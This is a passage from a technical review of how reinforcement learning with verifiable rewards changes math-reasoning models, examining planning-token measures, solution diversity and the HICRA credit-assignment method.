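Other papers classify tokens differently. *Multi-Step Likelihood-Ratio Correction for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses rules to give formatting its own class, which includes line breaks, brackets and the command that draws the answer box. It also separates connectives, which link steps, from "reasoning actions", the verbs and other words that introduce a step. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) identifies planning tokens by keywords and execution tokens by patterns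 that match arithmetic and symbols, so a token doesn't count as execution just because it matches no planning keyword. The paper describes its method as a coarse proxy that misses planning without explicit markers, a limitation that strategic grams share.

The method describes planning phrases as three to five words long, but the published list also includes single common words such as "so", "but" and "since", some phrases longer than five words, and the heading "## step". The paper's own example of a routine step, "so we add 5 to both sides", begins with a word on the planning list. In the worked solution above, counting "so" and "but" as planning phrases would raise the number of planning tokens from 8 to 11, and two of the three new ones only introduce the result of a calculation.

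Words this common could also distort semantic entropy. Suppose "so" appears 300 times at both checkpoints in the table, alongside the 100 other strategic grams. Semantic entropy then rises from 1.14 to 1.37 bits, an increase a quarter as large as the original. If the late model used "so" only 100 times, its semantic entropy would be 2.11 bits, even though its use of the other phrases would be the same.

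There is some case for including these words. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) scores tokens by counterfactual sensitivity, a measure meant to identify which tokens deserve more credit for the outcome. "So", "But", "Let" and "Wait" are among the most frequent words with large scores, while digits and equals signs dominate the group with scores near zero. But "The" and the full stop appear even more often among the large scores, and neither is plausibly a planning token. The table reports raw counts, which favour common tokens. It suggests that "so" and "but" often appear where the solution could go another way, but it does not show that they direct the solution.

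Wang and colleagues tested how much their results depend on the exact list by dropping 30% of the phrases at random. The trend in semantic entropy did not change, which they attribute partly to the measure itself. If all the phrases were equally common, losing 30% of them would lower semantic entropy by about half a bit at every checkpoint without changing the shape of the curve.

The test suggests that a few missing phrases probably don't matter, but it provides little information about systematic errors. If a third of the phrases on the list had nothing to do with planning, the same would be true of about a third of those left after a random cut. A more demanding test would remove all the single words and headings at once, or have several people label a sample of solutions by hand and compare their labels with the list's.

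### Planning tokens and uncertain tokens

A simpler way to find decision points would be to look for tokens where the model is unsure what to write next. Some researchers call these high-entropy tokens "forks", because different choices can send the solution in different directions. Wang and colleagues compared their planning tokens with the 30% of tokens that had the highest entropy. Most planning tokens were in this high-entropy group, but they made up less than 10% of it. Wang and colleagues suggest that many of the other tokens in the group reflect choices of phrasing or calculation that don't change the plan.

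These figures also imply that planning tokens make up less than 6% of all tokens. The high-entropy group contains 30% of all tokens, and fewer than 10% of the group are planning tokens, so high-entropy planning tokens are less than 3% of all tokens. They are also more than half of all planning tokens, which gives the 6% limit. Even if every planning token had high entropy, planning tokens would make up at most a fifth of the high-entropy group, so the asymmetry is partly due to how few planning tokens there are. They are still overrepresented in the group, since more than half of them have high entropy, compared with 30% of tokens in general.

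The comparison supports Wang and colleagues' argument that high entropy is a poor substitute for a planning label. The comparison can't show that the labels are right, because a planning decision missing from the list would count as a high-entropy execution token. The labels also cover whole phrases, though the choice often comes at the beginning, since a model that has written "let's try a different" is nearly certain to write "approach" next.

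### Finding planning positions from attention

In *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) look for planning inside the model rather than in the words it writes. A language model has many attention heads, components that draw on earlier tokens to compute the next one. Each head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens so far. Li and colleagues measured how far back each head places its weight on average, then classed the 30% of heads with the shortest distances as local and the 30% with the longest as global.

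Li and colleagues calculate the windowed average attention distance (WAAD) from the local heads. WAAD measures how far back a token attends on average, with any distance above 10 counted as 10. In the middle of a stock phrase, a token might put 90% of its attention on the previous token and 10% on one 50 places back, for a WAAD of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9. At the start of a new phrase, the split might be 40% and 60%, for a WAAD of 6.4. They call the tokens where WAAD peaks "preplan" tokens, because the model seems to draw on the earlier text before starting a new step.

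Future attention influence (FAI), calculated from the global heads, is the average attention that a token receives from later ones. Tokens with high FAI are called "anchors". On 70 GSM8K problems, the entropy at WAAD peaks was 0.36, compared with 0.24 for all tokens, which fits the idea that the model is making a choice there. About 53% of FAI peaks coincided with a WAAD peak or came just after one, compared with 37% expected by chance. The pattern of a preplan token followed by an anchor is therefore real, but nearly half of the anchors don't fit it. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern, with 40% of FAI peaks at or just after a WAAD peak, compared with 30% expected by chance.

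Li and colleagues also tested whether anchors affect what comes next. They replaced one token with another that the model considered likely, let the model continue, and compared the content words in the new continuation with those in the original. The overlap was 0.53 after changes to high-FAI tokens and 0.63 after changes to low-FAI tokens, and it was lower for the high-FAI tokens in 87% of trials. Planning may not explain all of this difference, because anchors include intermediate results, and changing one changes everything calculated from it even if the method stays the same.

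The ranking seems to identify tokens that matter for learning. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with extra weight on the advantages of the top 40% of tokens, using both attention measures. Its average score on five math benchmarks was 43.2, compared with 39.4 for ordinary GRPO and 39.6 with extra weight on random tokens. Extra weight on the bottom 40% reduced the score to 32.5.

But these tokens differ from Wang and colleagues' planning tokens, since an intermediate result can be an anchor and still count as execution under the phrase method. If strategic grams cover less than 6% of tokens in these solutions as well, they can make up at most 15% of an anchor class that includes 40% of tokens. Attention can reveal a decision that is never stated in the text, while a strategic gram is much easier for a person to read and check. Li and colleagues caution that attention maps are neither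 unbiased explanations nor a complete causal account of reasoning.

Their main analysis used Qwen3-4B-Base before any reinforcement learning, so the alternation between setting up a step and carrying it out was already present at the start. Finding out whether it changes during a run would require the same measurements at successive checkpoints.

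## The reported shift from execution to planning

Wang and colleagues tracked planning and execution tokens during the training of eight language and vision-language models. In several of the models, confidence in routine steps rose quickly, and strategic phrases then became more varied as answers grew longer and more accurate. Wang and colleagues argue that routine errors limit a model's performance at first, because one arithmetic mistake can ruin a whole solution, and that once routine steps are reliable, further gains come mainly from exploring strategies.

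The curves are good evidence that the model's writing changes in this way, but weaker evidence that it has more strategies to choose from. Other researchers have found that RLVR narrows the range of solutions a model gives to any one problem.

### The curves

The relative perplexity of execution tokens drops steeply at the start of training and then flattens. Their token entropy also falls sharply. It is lower than that of planning tokens throughout training, so the gap between the two classes is not evidence of phases. The early drop is better evidence, although formatting may explain part of it. Part of the flattening may occur because perplexity has a lower limit.

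Semantic entropy, which measures how much the strategic phrases vary, rises steadily on the Qwen models and turns upward later on Llama. Conditional entropy, which measures how much the routine steps after each strategic phrase vary, stays roughly level. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model finds new ways to combine routine skills and gains little from varying the skills themselves.

Response length and accuracy rise along with semantic entropy. Over full GRPO runs, accuracy on MATH-500 went from 55.6% to 77.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Base and from 63.8% to 83.0% for Qwen3-4B-Base. Wang and colleagues gave credit only for boxed answers, so some of this gain may come from formatting. The correlation among the three curves is also weak evidence of causation, because any quantities that climb throughout a run will correlate.

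Wang and colleagues call the phases "overlapping", and the overlap seems large on the Qwen models. If semantic entropy rises steadily on those models, strategic phrases were already becoming more varied while confidence in routine steps was still growing. The boundary then marks only the point where execution levels off. The later upturn in semantic entropy on Llama looks more like one phase following the other, though some of the eight models skip the first phase and one Llama model never leaves it.

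### Aha moments

DeepSeek's researchers used the phrase "aha moment" for a point in R1-Zero's training when the model began to interrupt its solutions with remarks such as "wait" and re-examine its work. Wang and colleagues explain such moments as visible signs that a model has discovered and is reinforcing a powerful strategy such as self-reflection. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* adopts this explanation and says the new ability arrives suddenly. However, the semantic entropy curves rise gradually, which doesn't support a sudden arrival.

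"Discovery" may also be too strong a word, because in one case RLVR seems to have strengthened an existing behavior. Liu and colleagues gave 500 math problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. Even before reinforcement learning, its responses included "Aha", "wait" and suggestions to check the problem again. R1-Zero's responses included such reflection more often, but those that did were not necessarily more accurate.

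d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of approach in more than a million solutions. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama models with GRPO and sampled solutions every 50 steps. All the models worked on math problems, and the smallest also worked on cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then flagged solutions that explicitly dropped one approach for another. It flagged about 6% of them, and the share did not grow with training.

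On math problems, the smallest model was right in 14% of the flagged solutions and 33% of the others. Much of that gap reflects problem difficulty, because it shrinks to about 8 points among solutions to the same problem. The remaining gap doesn't prove that changing course does harm, since a model may change course mostly when an attempt is already failing. Reconsidering can even help, as the model's math accuracy rose from 32% to 41% when d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro queried it a second time with an instruction to reconsider.

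These results count against the idea that spontaneous changes of course drive the gains from RLVR. They are weaker evidence against Wang and colleagues' wider claim about planning, which also covers deductions introduced by phrases such as "we can use the fact that". The runs were also less successful, with gains of 4 to 8 points on math, so they may have ended before the models reached a planning phase. In addition, GPT-4o could flag only changes that the model put into words.

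### Longer answers

Wang and colleagues explain the growth in length the same way, arguing that case analysis, planning and checking take more words than direct calculation. This is plausible, but answers can also lengthen for other reasons. Wang and colleagues raised the response limit during their runs, and Liu and colleagues showed that GRPO penalises long wrong answers too lightly because it divides each answer's loss by its length.

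*Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on reinforcement learning with models of up to a trillion parameters, compares two ways of weighting tokens. Answers grew much longer when every token had equal weight, but stayed the same length when each answer's contribution was divided by its length. Liu and colleagues attributed growth in length to this division, but both effects can exist. With equal weights, a correct 1,000-token answer has ten times the total influence of a correct 100-token answer, which favours long correct answers. The division instead favours long wrong answers. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the other settings and on how often long answers are right.

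*Ring-Zero* also reports that answers grew longer on easy questions that the model already got right on its first attempt. If the researchers selected these questions anew from each batch, some of the growth may come from harder questions joining the group as the model improved. That can't explain another result, in which doubling the response limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average length but barely improved the reward. Growth in length is therefore poor evidence of better planning unless accuracy under a fixed limit also rises.

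### How semantic entropy can rise without more strategies

Longer answers can raise semantic entropy even if the model always follows the same plan. Suppose every solution at an early checkpoint contains "let's denote" and "we can use" once each, so semantic entropy is 1 bit. If every solution later ends with a check that adds "let me verify" and "to confirm", semantic entropy rises to 2 bits. The model has learned to check its work, which may well make it more accurate, but its solutions still all follow the same plan.

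Longer answers also provide more phrases to count, so rare ones are more likely to appear. Entropy estimated from N phrases is too low by roughly (K − 1)/2N nats, where K is the number of different phrases in use. With 250 different phrases and a sample of 1,000, the error is about 0.12 nats (0.18 bits), and doubling the length of the answers would halve it. With a sample of 100,000, it is negligible. Counting the same number of phrases at every checkpoint would remove this effect, but not the effect of the added checks.

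Because semantic entropy pools phrases from different problems, it can also rise while variety within each problem falls. It is the sum of two parts:

H(phrase) = H(phrase | problem) + I(phrase; problem)

The first term is the average variety of phrases within a problem. The second, the mutual information, measures how much the choice of phrase depends on the problem. Suppose two problems come up equally often, and a model approaches each one either by splitting it into cases or by working backwards.

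| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A: cases / backwards | 80% / 20% | 100% / 0% |
| Problem B: cases / backwards | 80% / 20% | 0% / 100% |
| Pooled entropy | 0.72 bits | 1.00 bits |
| Average entropy within a problem | 0.72 bits | 0 bits |
| Mutual information | 0 bits | 1.00 bits |

Late in training, the model has matched a method to each problem and no longer tries the alternative. As a result, semantic entropy rises even though the model explores less on each problem.

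### Solutions that converge on a few structures

Measurements of variety among responses to the same problem mostly show a decline. In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base for 200 steps, once with GRPO and once with DAPO, a variant that encourages exploration. Wang and colleagues used a similar set-up in one of their experiments, with the same base model and an overlapping source of training problems.

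At each checkpoint, Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to each of 300 training problems. They measured how many distinct word sequences the solutions contained (corrected for length), how the solutions related logically to each other, and how similar they were in meaning. The solutions to each problem became steadily less varied on all three measures under both algorithms.

The variety of word sequences also fell when they pooled all 300 problems. This doesn't directly contradict the rise in semantic entropy, because the word-sequence measure covers all the text, and planning tokens make up less than 6% of it by Wang and colleagues' figures. A drop in the variety of wording in routine steps could easily hide an increase in the variety of planning phrases.

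To find out which text was becoming uniform, Zhang and colleagues looked for three-word sequences that appeared in at least half of the solutions to a problem. The number of these shared sequences grew fastest in equations and other symbolic steps. Between steps 50 and 200, the number of shared symbolic sequences rose from 856 to 4,673 on training problems and from 840 to 3,476 on problems outside the training set. These counts are not corrected for length, so longer solutions could account for some of the increase.

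Shared stock phrases increased more slowly. Zhang and colleagues describe phrases such as "to solve this problem" and "let's denote" as filler that adds nothing to the core reasoning, but Wang and colleagues include both in their list of strategic phrases. The two groups therefore disagree about whether these phrases count as planning.

Zhang and colleagues also grouped the solutions to each problem by the symbolic steps they shared. Most training problems had two to four groups, so the model still used more than one derivation. About 45% of training problems had at most two groups, compared with 22% of problems outside the training set. Repeated training on the same problems seems to strengthen the convergence, but shared steps also increased on new problems, which suggests that some of the convergence carries over.

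*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that models undergoing reinforcement learning also gave fewer distinct final answers per question than the base model. The drop was even larger on questions for which no sampled answer had yet been right. Training had no correct answers to reinforce on those questions, so the decline must have spread from other questions.

### Solution coverage on Countdown

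*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) uses Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers, each used once, to reach a target. A program can list every solution to a Countdown puzzle, while nobody has a complete list for ordinary math problems. The paper defines solution coverage as the share of a puzzle's solutions that appear at least once in 320 attempts, averaged over puzzles. Solutions that differ only in the order of an addition or multiplication count as one.

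They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, the predecessor of GRPO, and tested it on 150 new puzzles.

| Training step | Accuracy (pass@1) | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| 25 | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 33.7% |
| 75 | 12.9% | 28.3% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 15.2% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 11.1% |

Coverage more than tripled by step 50 and then fell 67% from its peak, while accuracy rose more than fivefold. The final model still covered slightly more solutions than the untrained one. Fewer than 3% of the untrained model's answers had a valid format, so much of the early rise probably came from better formatting.

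Coverage fell even on puzzles that the model could still solve. On the 58 puzzles that it solved at both step 50 and step 275, coverage halved from 56% to 29% while accuracy rose from 12% to 74%. Zhou and Li found a similar decline in a public series of GRPO checkpoints based on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Between steps 25 and 450, coverage fell from 46.7% to 26.8% as accuracy rose from 12.1% to 42.9%.

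#### Where the narrowing happens

Zhou and Li group a puzzle's solutions by their first number and operation, which they call the entrance. To make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, for example, the entrance "4 ×" leads to both 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. The chance of solving a puzzle through a given entrance is

P(choose the entrance) × P(finish correctly, given the entrance).

A solution can disappear because either factor shrinks. To find out which one did, Zhou and Li measured the probability the model assigned to each token of valid, program-written solutions at an early and a late checkpoint. In the PPO run, the log-probability fell by 4.50 nats per token before the solution's first operation and by 0.28 nats per token after it. The ratio of the two drops was 16 in the PPO run and 11 in the GRPO run.

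These ratios overstate the concentration somewhat, because the opening is much shorter than the rest of the solution. In total, the PPO model's log-probability fell by 8.5 nats before the first operation and 3.1 nats after it, so the opening still accounts for about 74% of the change.

Zhou and Li also supplied the entrance themselves, with a prompt such as "Let me try: 4 ×". With this help, the model solved a puzzle through a designated entrance 11.3% of the time at step 50 and 21.2% at step 275, so it had become better at finishing these solutions. But it had largely stopped starting them on its own, and without the prompt its success rate at step 275 was 1.8%.

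Zhou and Li identified 28 entrances that the model had used at step 50 but never chose in 320 attempts at step 275. When they supplied these entrances, the model succeeded 53% of the time, about as often as at step 50. It succeeded only 9% of the time on a broader set of 276 unused entrances. Many of the unused routes were therefore hard for the model even when it was given the entrance.

Blending the last layers of the step-275 model with those from step 50 recovered some of the lost variety, raising coverage from 11.1% to 15.2% without reducing accuracy. Asking the model for a different method had little effect.

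#### Beyond Countdown

Zhou and Li used the variety of first calculations as a proxy for the variety of ways into a problem. Across six math benchmarks, the entropy of first calculations was 30% lower in an RLVR-trained Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters than in its base model, and 41% lower at 14 billion. On one GSM8K problem, 10 of the smaller base model's 59 correct solutions worked backwards from the final number. After RLVR, none of the 64 correct solutions did, and 53 set up the same equation.

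OLMo-3 7B, which had gone through supervised fine-tuning and preference training before RLVR, narrowed much less. RLVR raised its average accuracy from 50.8% to 61.3%, while the entropy of its first calculation fell only about 10%, from 1.27 to 1.14 nats. Strong narrowing is thus common in these experiments, but accuracy can rise without it. The Countdown result comes from two runs on 3-billion-parameter models, and the PPO run used one attempt per question and no penalty for drifting from the original model, which may have made narrowing more likely.

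### Where the findings conflict

Semantic entropy can rise while solution coverage falls in the same model, because semantic entropy describes phrases pooled over many problems and coverage describes the solutions to one puzzle. A model could use a wider variety of strategic phrases overall and still begin every attempt at a given puzzle the same way. Someone counting strategic phrases would also miss a switch from "4 ×" to "7 ×", since neither is on the list.

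Wang and colleagues interpret the rise as the model "actively expanding its repertoire of strategic plans". This claim is compatible with the narrowing results if it means that the model uses a wider range of moves across its work as a whole. But if it means that the model tries more approaches to a given problem, the evidence from Zhang and colleagues and from Zhou and Li suggests the opposite.

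Zhou and Li attribute 34.5% of the PPO model's improvement on Countdown between steps 50 and 275 to choosing better first operations, or "entrances", and 65.5% to finishing more reliably. They call finishing "execution", but the term covers everything after the first operation, including the choice of the remaining numbers and operations, and much of that is planning in the ordinary sense. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict the claim that planning drives the later gains. Better entrances were not the main source of improvement, but the figures do not show how much of the rest was better arithmetic.

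Counting distinct correct strategies for each problem would test the stronger claim more directly. *EliteReplay* (2026), which proposes a training method that preserves diverse solutions, defines such a measure, U@k. It is the expected number of different correct strategies among k attempts. If c of n attempts are correct and use a particular strategy, that strategy contributes

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

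where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Suppose that 10 of 16 early attempts solve a problem with an equation, 2 solve it by working backwards and 4 fail. U@4 is then 0.99 + 0.45 = 1.44. If 15 late attempts succeed and all use the equation, accuracy has risen from 75% to 94% and U@4 has fallen to 1. *EliteReplay* also measures retention, the share of the base model's correct strategies that survive training, which would be one half here.

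The choice of problems matters for such a test. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that very easy and very hard problems often allow few distinct approaches, and restricts its main analysis to problems with at least three. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) found that the diversity of untrained models' solutions did not vary consistently with their accuracy across difficulty levels, so difficulty is not a reliable proxy for variety. A change in the mix of problems could therefore be mistaken for a change in the model.

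## Tests of whether planning causes the later gains

A model that improves for some other reason may start using more varied strategic phrases as a side effect, so a rise in both variety and accuracy doesn't show that better planning caused the gains. To test whether it did, researchers have to change how a model plans and measure whether its accuracy changes.

Two groups have run experiments that come close to testing whether planning causes the later gains. Wang and colleagues gave planning tokens extra weight during training. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, inserted a trained model's word choices into an untrained model's solutions.

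### Extra weight for planning tokens

Wang and colleagues argue that GRPO's equal treatment of all tokens dilutes the learning signal once planning has become the bottleneck, because so few tokens are planning tokens. Their variant, Hierarchy-Aware Credit Assignment (HICRA), adjusts the advantage of any token that belongs to a strategic gram:

A′ = A + 0.2 × |A| for planning tokens

A′ = A for all other tokens

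Here A is the attempt's reward minus the group's average, without division by the standard deviation. With one success among four attempts, the value for planning tokens rises from 0.75 to 0.90 in the correct attempt and from −0.25 to −0.20 in the wrong ones. Execution tokens stay at 0.75 and −0.25. Training therefore reinforces planning tokens more than execution tokens after a success and penalizes them less after a failure. Wang and colleagues expect this to start a feedback loop in which the model tries more strategies and finds good ones sooner, and training reinforces those more strongly.

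Because of this asymmetry, HICRA rewards planning language in general as well as planning that works. Suppose the same planning token appears once in each of the four attempts. Under GRPO, the pushes on it cancel out (0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0), which makes sense because the token didn't separate the success from the failures. Under HICRA, they add up to 0.90 − 3 × 0.20 = +0.30, so training tends to make the token more common. A planning phrase gets a net upward push unless it is at least 1.5 times as common in wrong attempts as in right ones.

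Wang and colleagues report that both semantic entropy and accuracy stayed higher under HICRA than under GRPO, and conclude that strategic exploration drives the improvement. But HICRA acts directly on the phrases that semantic entropy counts, so it could raise the measure even if the extra variety did nothing for accuracy.

### HICRA against GRPO

The table gives HICRA's score minus GRPO's in percentage points, calculated from the scores in the paper. The paper lists the first difference as 5.4, which doesn't match those scores. Minerva and Olympiad are two more sets of hard problems.

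| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | Minerva | Olympiad | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | +4.6 | +5.1 | +1.0 | +1.7 | +0.7 | −0.7 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking mode off | +2.8 | +3.3 | +0.2 | +5.7 | +1.1 | +4.1 | +2.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | +6.1 | +3.8 | +6.0 | +2.8 | +3.6 | +2.3 | +4.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.6 | +0.3 | +1.8 | +2.1 | −1.4 | +0.9 | +0.5 |
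| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | +2.5 | +3.4 | +2.6 | +8.4 | +1.8 | +4.0 | +3.8 |

HICRA did better than GRPO in 27 of the 30 comparisons. It made little difference to Llama, which scored lower on two benchmarks, and it slightly lowered the Olympiad score of Qwen3-4B-Instruct. On two models that also process images, HICRA beat GRPO in seven of eight comparisons. The largest gap was 7.0 points on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics in images, where MiMO-VL scored 77.0% before training, 73.7% after GRPO and 80.7% after HICRA. GRPO's lowering of the model's original score accounts for 3.3 points of that gap.

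Most of these gains are small compared with the likely noise. Each AIME has 30 problems, so reliably solving one more adds 3.3 points. The scores also don't include a spread across repeated training runs, so it is hard to tell how much GRPO results vary with the random seed. The consistency across models is better evidence than any single gain, although the six benchmarks for each model all test the same pair of training runs, so they are not independent.

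The Qwen2.5-7B-Base results also probably contain a copying error. HICRA's scores on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH-500 and Olympiad (18.8%, 14.8%, 80.2% and 45.9%) are identical to those listed for Open-Reasoner-Zero, another group's training recipe, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The later conference version gives the same HICRA scores on the first three benchmarks. If the error is in the Open-Reasoner-Zero row, it doesn't affect HICRA's gains. If both rows are correct, a recipe that gives planning no special treatment did about as well, and HICRA's lead over GRPO on this model is weak evidence about the effect of planning. The Qwen3-4B-Base results are cleaner evidence.

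### Boosting other tokens

Wang and colleagues tested whether HICRA helps simply by encouraging variety, wherever it occurs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base with GRPO plus entropy regularisation, which rewards uncertainty at every token. Token entropy rose and answers grew much longer, but accuracy stagnated. They conclude that exploration has to focus on strategy.

Entropy regularisation's average score was 4.0 points below GRPO's, mostly because of MATH-500, where it scored 57.4%, about 20 points below GRPO. On the other five benchmarks, the average difference was only 0.8 points. The MATH-500 score barely exceeds the untrained model's 55.6%, yet the same training raised the score on the harder Olympiad problems from 25.9% to 40.6%. Overlong answers should have hurt the Olympiad score at least as much, so the MATH-500 figure may be a misprint.

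Besides having a different target, entropy regularisation rewards uncertainty whether or not an attempt succeeds, whereas HICRA rescales an advantage that depends on success. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025), which Wang and colleagues cite for this baseline, proposes a method closer to HICRA. The method adds a capped entropy term to each token's advantage, so that uncertain tokens in good attempts get more credit. The paper reports gains with both GRPO and PPO, so the failure of entropy regularisation doesn't rule out other kinds of entropy bonus.

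A better control would apply HICRA's formula to different tokens. According to a summary on the website Paper Notes, Wang and colleagues ran a "placebo" of this kind for the version they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. The placebo boosted random phrases instead of strategic grams. Another variant boosted tokens according to their entropy.

| Method (Qwen2.5-7B-Base) | Tokens favoured | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
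|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None | 16.3% | 11.4% |
| Entropy regularisation | All, for uncertainty | 16.0% | 9.3% |
| High-entropy advantage | Uncertain tokens | 15.8% | 11.4% |
| Placebo HICRA | Random phrases | 14.6% | 9.3% |
| HICRA | Strategic grams | 18.8% | 14.8% |

HICRA beat the placebo by 4.2 and 5.5 points, which is the best evidence so far that the choice of phrases matters. In Li and colleagues' attention-based experiments, extra weight on random tokens also brought almost no gain. Human annotators judged that 86% of the strategic grams guide the solution or propose a plan, so HICRA seems mostly to boost the phrases it is meant to.

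The placebo result also shows how uncertain these comparisons are. The placebo scored 1.7 and 2.1 points below GRPO, although boosting random phrases should have made little difference. If that shortfall is noise, HICRA's lead of 2.5 and 3.4 points over GRPO is not much larger than the noise. If it is real, boosting random phrases does harm, and the comparison with the placebo exaggerates HICRA's benefit. Both HICRA scores in this table are also among the four that match Open-Reasoner-Zero's. A more convincing control would boost phrases that are as common as strategic grams but don't direct the solution, such as "the value of x", and would be run on several models with several random seeds.

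### Why HICRA doesn't test the timing

HICRA gives planning tokens extra weight throughout training, so even a large and certain gain would show only that the extra weight helps at some point in the run. It might help most in the first 50 steps, which would contradict the claim that planning becomes the main source of gains later in training.

One test would be to boost planning tokens during only part of training. If the phase account is right, boosting them only after execution has levelled off should preserve most of HICRA's benefit, while boosting them only before then should bring little. Boosting execution tokens should instead help mostly before that point. Each condition would need the same number of boosted updates, so that differences reflect timing rather than the total extra weight. A stricter test would exclude planning tokens from updates once execution has levelled off. If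 planning drives the later gains, accuracy should then stop rising.

The Llama result comes closest to being evidence about timing. Wang and colleagues suggest that HICRA fails on Llama because the model can't yet carry out its plans reliably, so encouraging more plans doesn't help. This fits the phase account, but they proposed the explanation after seeing the result, and Llama differs from Qwen in many other ways. They also trained Llama with an additional filter on the questions, because too many groups of attempts gave no learning signal.

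The Qwen3 models don't show the same relationship. Qwen3-4B-Instruct largely skipped the execution phase, so it spent more of its run in the phase where planning is supposed to matter most, and one would expect HICRA to help it more than it helps Qwen3-4B-Base. But on the two AIMEs, where neither model is near the maximum score, the average gains were almost identical (4.9 and 5.0 points).

### Sorting the failures

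Wang and colleagues also looked at why attempts fail. After reading some failures themselves, they gave GPT-4o a problem, a reference solution and a failed attempt, and asked it to choose the most important reason for the failure from four options:

- the attempt has little to do with the problem
- it makes a mistake in a concrete step, such as algebra or substitution
- it has a flawed plan, a conceptual error or a mistaken strategic move
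- it is in fact acceptable

They then merged the answers into "planning and strategy" errors and "others". On every model they examined, planning errors fell more than other errors during training. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, other errors didn't fall at all.

This suggests that training does more than remove arithmetic slips, but the size of the drop can be misleading. Suppose that 60 of 100 attempts fail at first, 45 because of planning and 15 for other reasons. If both kinds of error become 40% rarer, planning errors fall by 18 and other errors by 6. The drop in planning errors is larger only because there were more of them to begin with.

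GPT-4o can also give only one reason per failure, so it will probably label an attempt with both a bad plan and an arithmetic slip as a planning error. If training fixes the plan but not the slip, the next such attempt moves into "others". The count of other errors can therefore stay level, or even rise, while the model's arithmetic improves.

The grading may also overcount planning errors. GPT-4o was instructed to find where the attempt diverged from the reference solution, so it may mark an unusual but valid method as a planning error when the actual mistake is a later miscalculation. The planning option is also broad enough to include a failure to check one's work. If "others" contains the irrelevant and acceptable attempts, as its name suggests, it doesn't count only execution errors. Having people grade a sample of the same failures would show how much these problems affect the counts.

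The result also fits poorly with the phase account. If routine mistakes limit the model at first, execution errors should fall early, before planning errors do. Yet on Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the non-planning errors never fell. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the model did become more reliable in routine steps but still got answers wrong because its strategies were flawed. If so, strategy limited this model from the start.

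### Borrowing words from the trained model

In an October 2026 study, Zhang, Lu and colleagues started with a finished RLVR model and asked which of its choices the base model needs in order to do equally well. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO for 460 steps, which raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3% on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. They then had the base and trained models write solutions together.

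1. Both models read the problem and the solution so far, and each picks out the next token it considers most probable.
2. If the two picks differ, the trained model's pick goes into the solution.
3. If the picks agree, the untrained model samples the next token as it normally would.

The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, and accuracy reached 18.4%. This recovered 90.5% of the gain from training (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, the same procedure recovered all of the gain for this pair of models, 89% for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 pair and 87% for a Llama pair.

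Although only four per cent of the tokens were borrowed, that came to about 250 in a typical solution, and each one influenced everything the untrained model wrote afterwards. The average solution grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, close to the trained model's 6,504.

Further experiments tested the first word separately from the rest. The trained model nearly always opens with "Alright, I have this problem", and "Alright" was the first borrowed token in every solution.

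| Condition | Accuracy | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Untrained model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same, using its own top choice wherever the models disagree | 14.7% | 51% |
| Trained model's choice wherever the models disagree | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

The single word "Alright" thus recovered about a third of the gain. The exact share is uncertain because the untrained model's accuracy varied between 8.2% and 10.3% across evaluations, and extending the opening to "Alright, I" lowered accuracy to 11.6%. The trained model's later choices added 5.2 points to the accuracy reached with "Alright" alone (confidence interval 3.1 to 7.6), so they contribute more than the opening does.

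The third condition in the table tests whether the untrained model only needs to be more decisive at these points. Greater decisiveness added 1.5 points, but most of the benefit came from the trained model's different choices. Zhang, Lu and colleagues found a similar result with a sampler that favours whole solutions to which the untrained model already assigns high probability. It recovered 18% of the gain on MATH-500 and brought no consistent gain on AIME. The sampler also raised the share of AIME solutions without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, so the method may have failed partly for technical reasons. Still, these results make it unlikely that the gain on hard problems comes only from making the untrained model's likely choices more likely.

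### Are the borrowed words planning decisions?

Some of the trained model's word choices are clearly planning decisions. One AIME problem is to count the pairs of integers that satisfy an equation. The solutions form two families, and in one jointly written solution, the untrained model counted 51 pairs in one family and 67 in the other, totaling 118. The untrained model would then have started a new section, but the trained model chose "Wait" instead. The solution then checked for overlap, found that one pair belonged to both families, and gave the correct answer, 117. The untrained model wrote most of the check. On its own, the untrained model had failed this problem in all 16 attempts, while the joint procedure solved it in 10 of 16.

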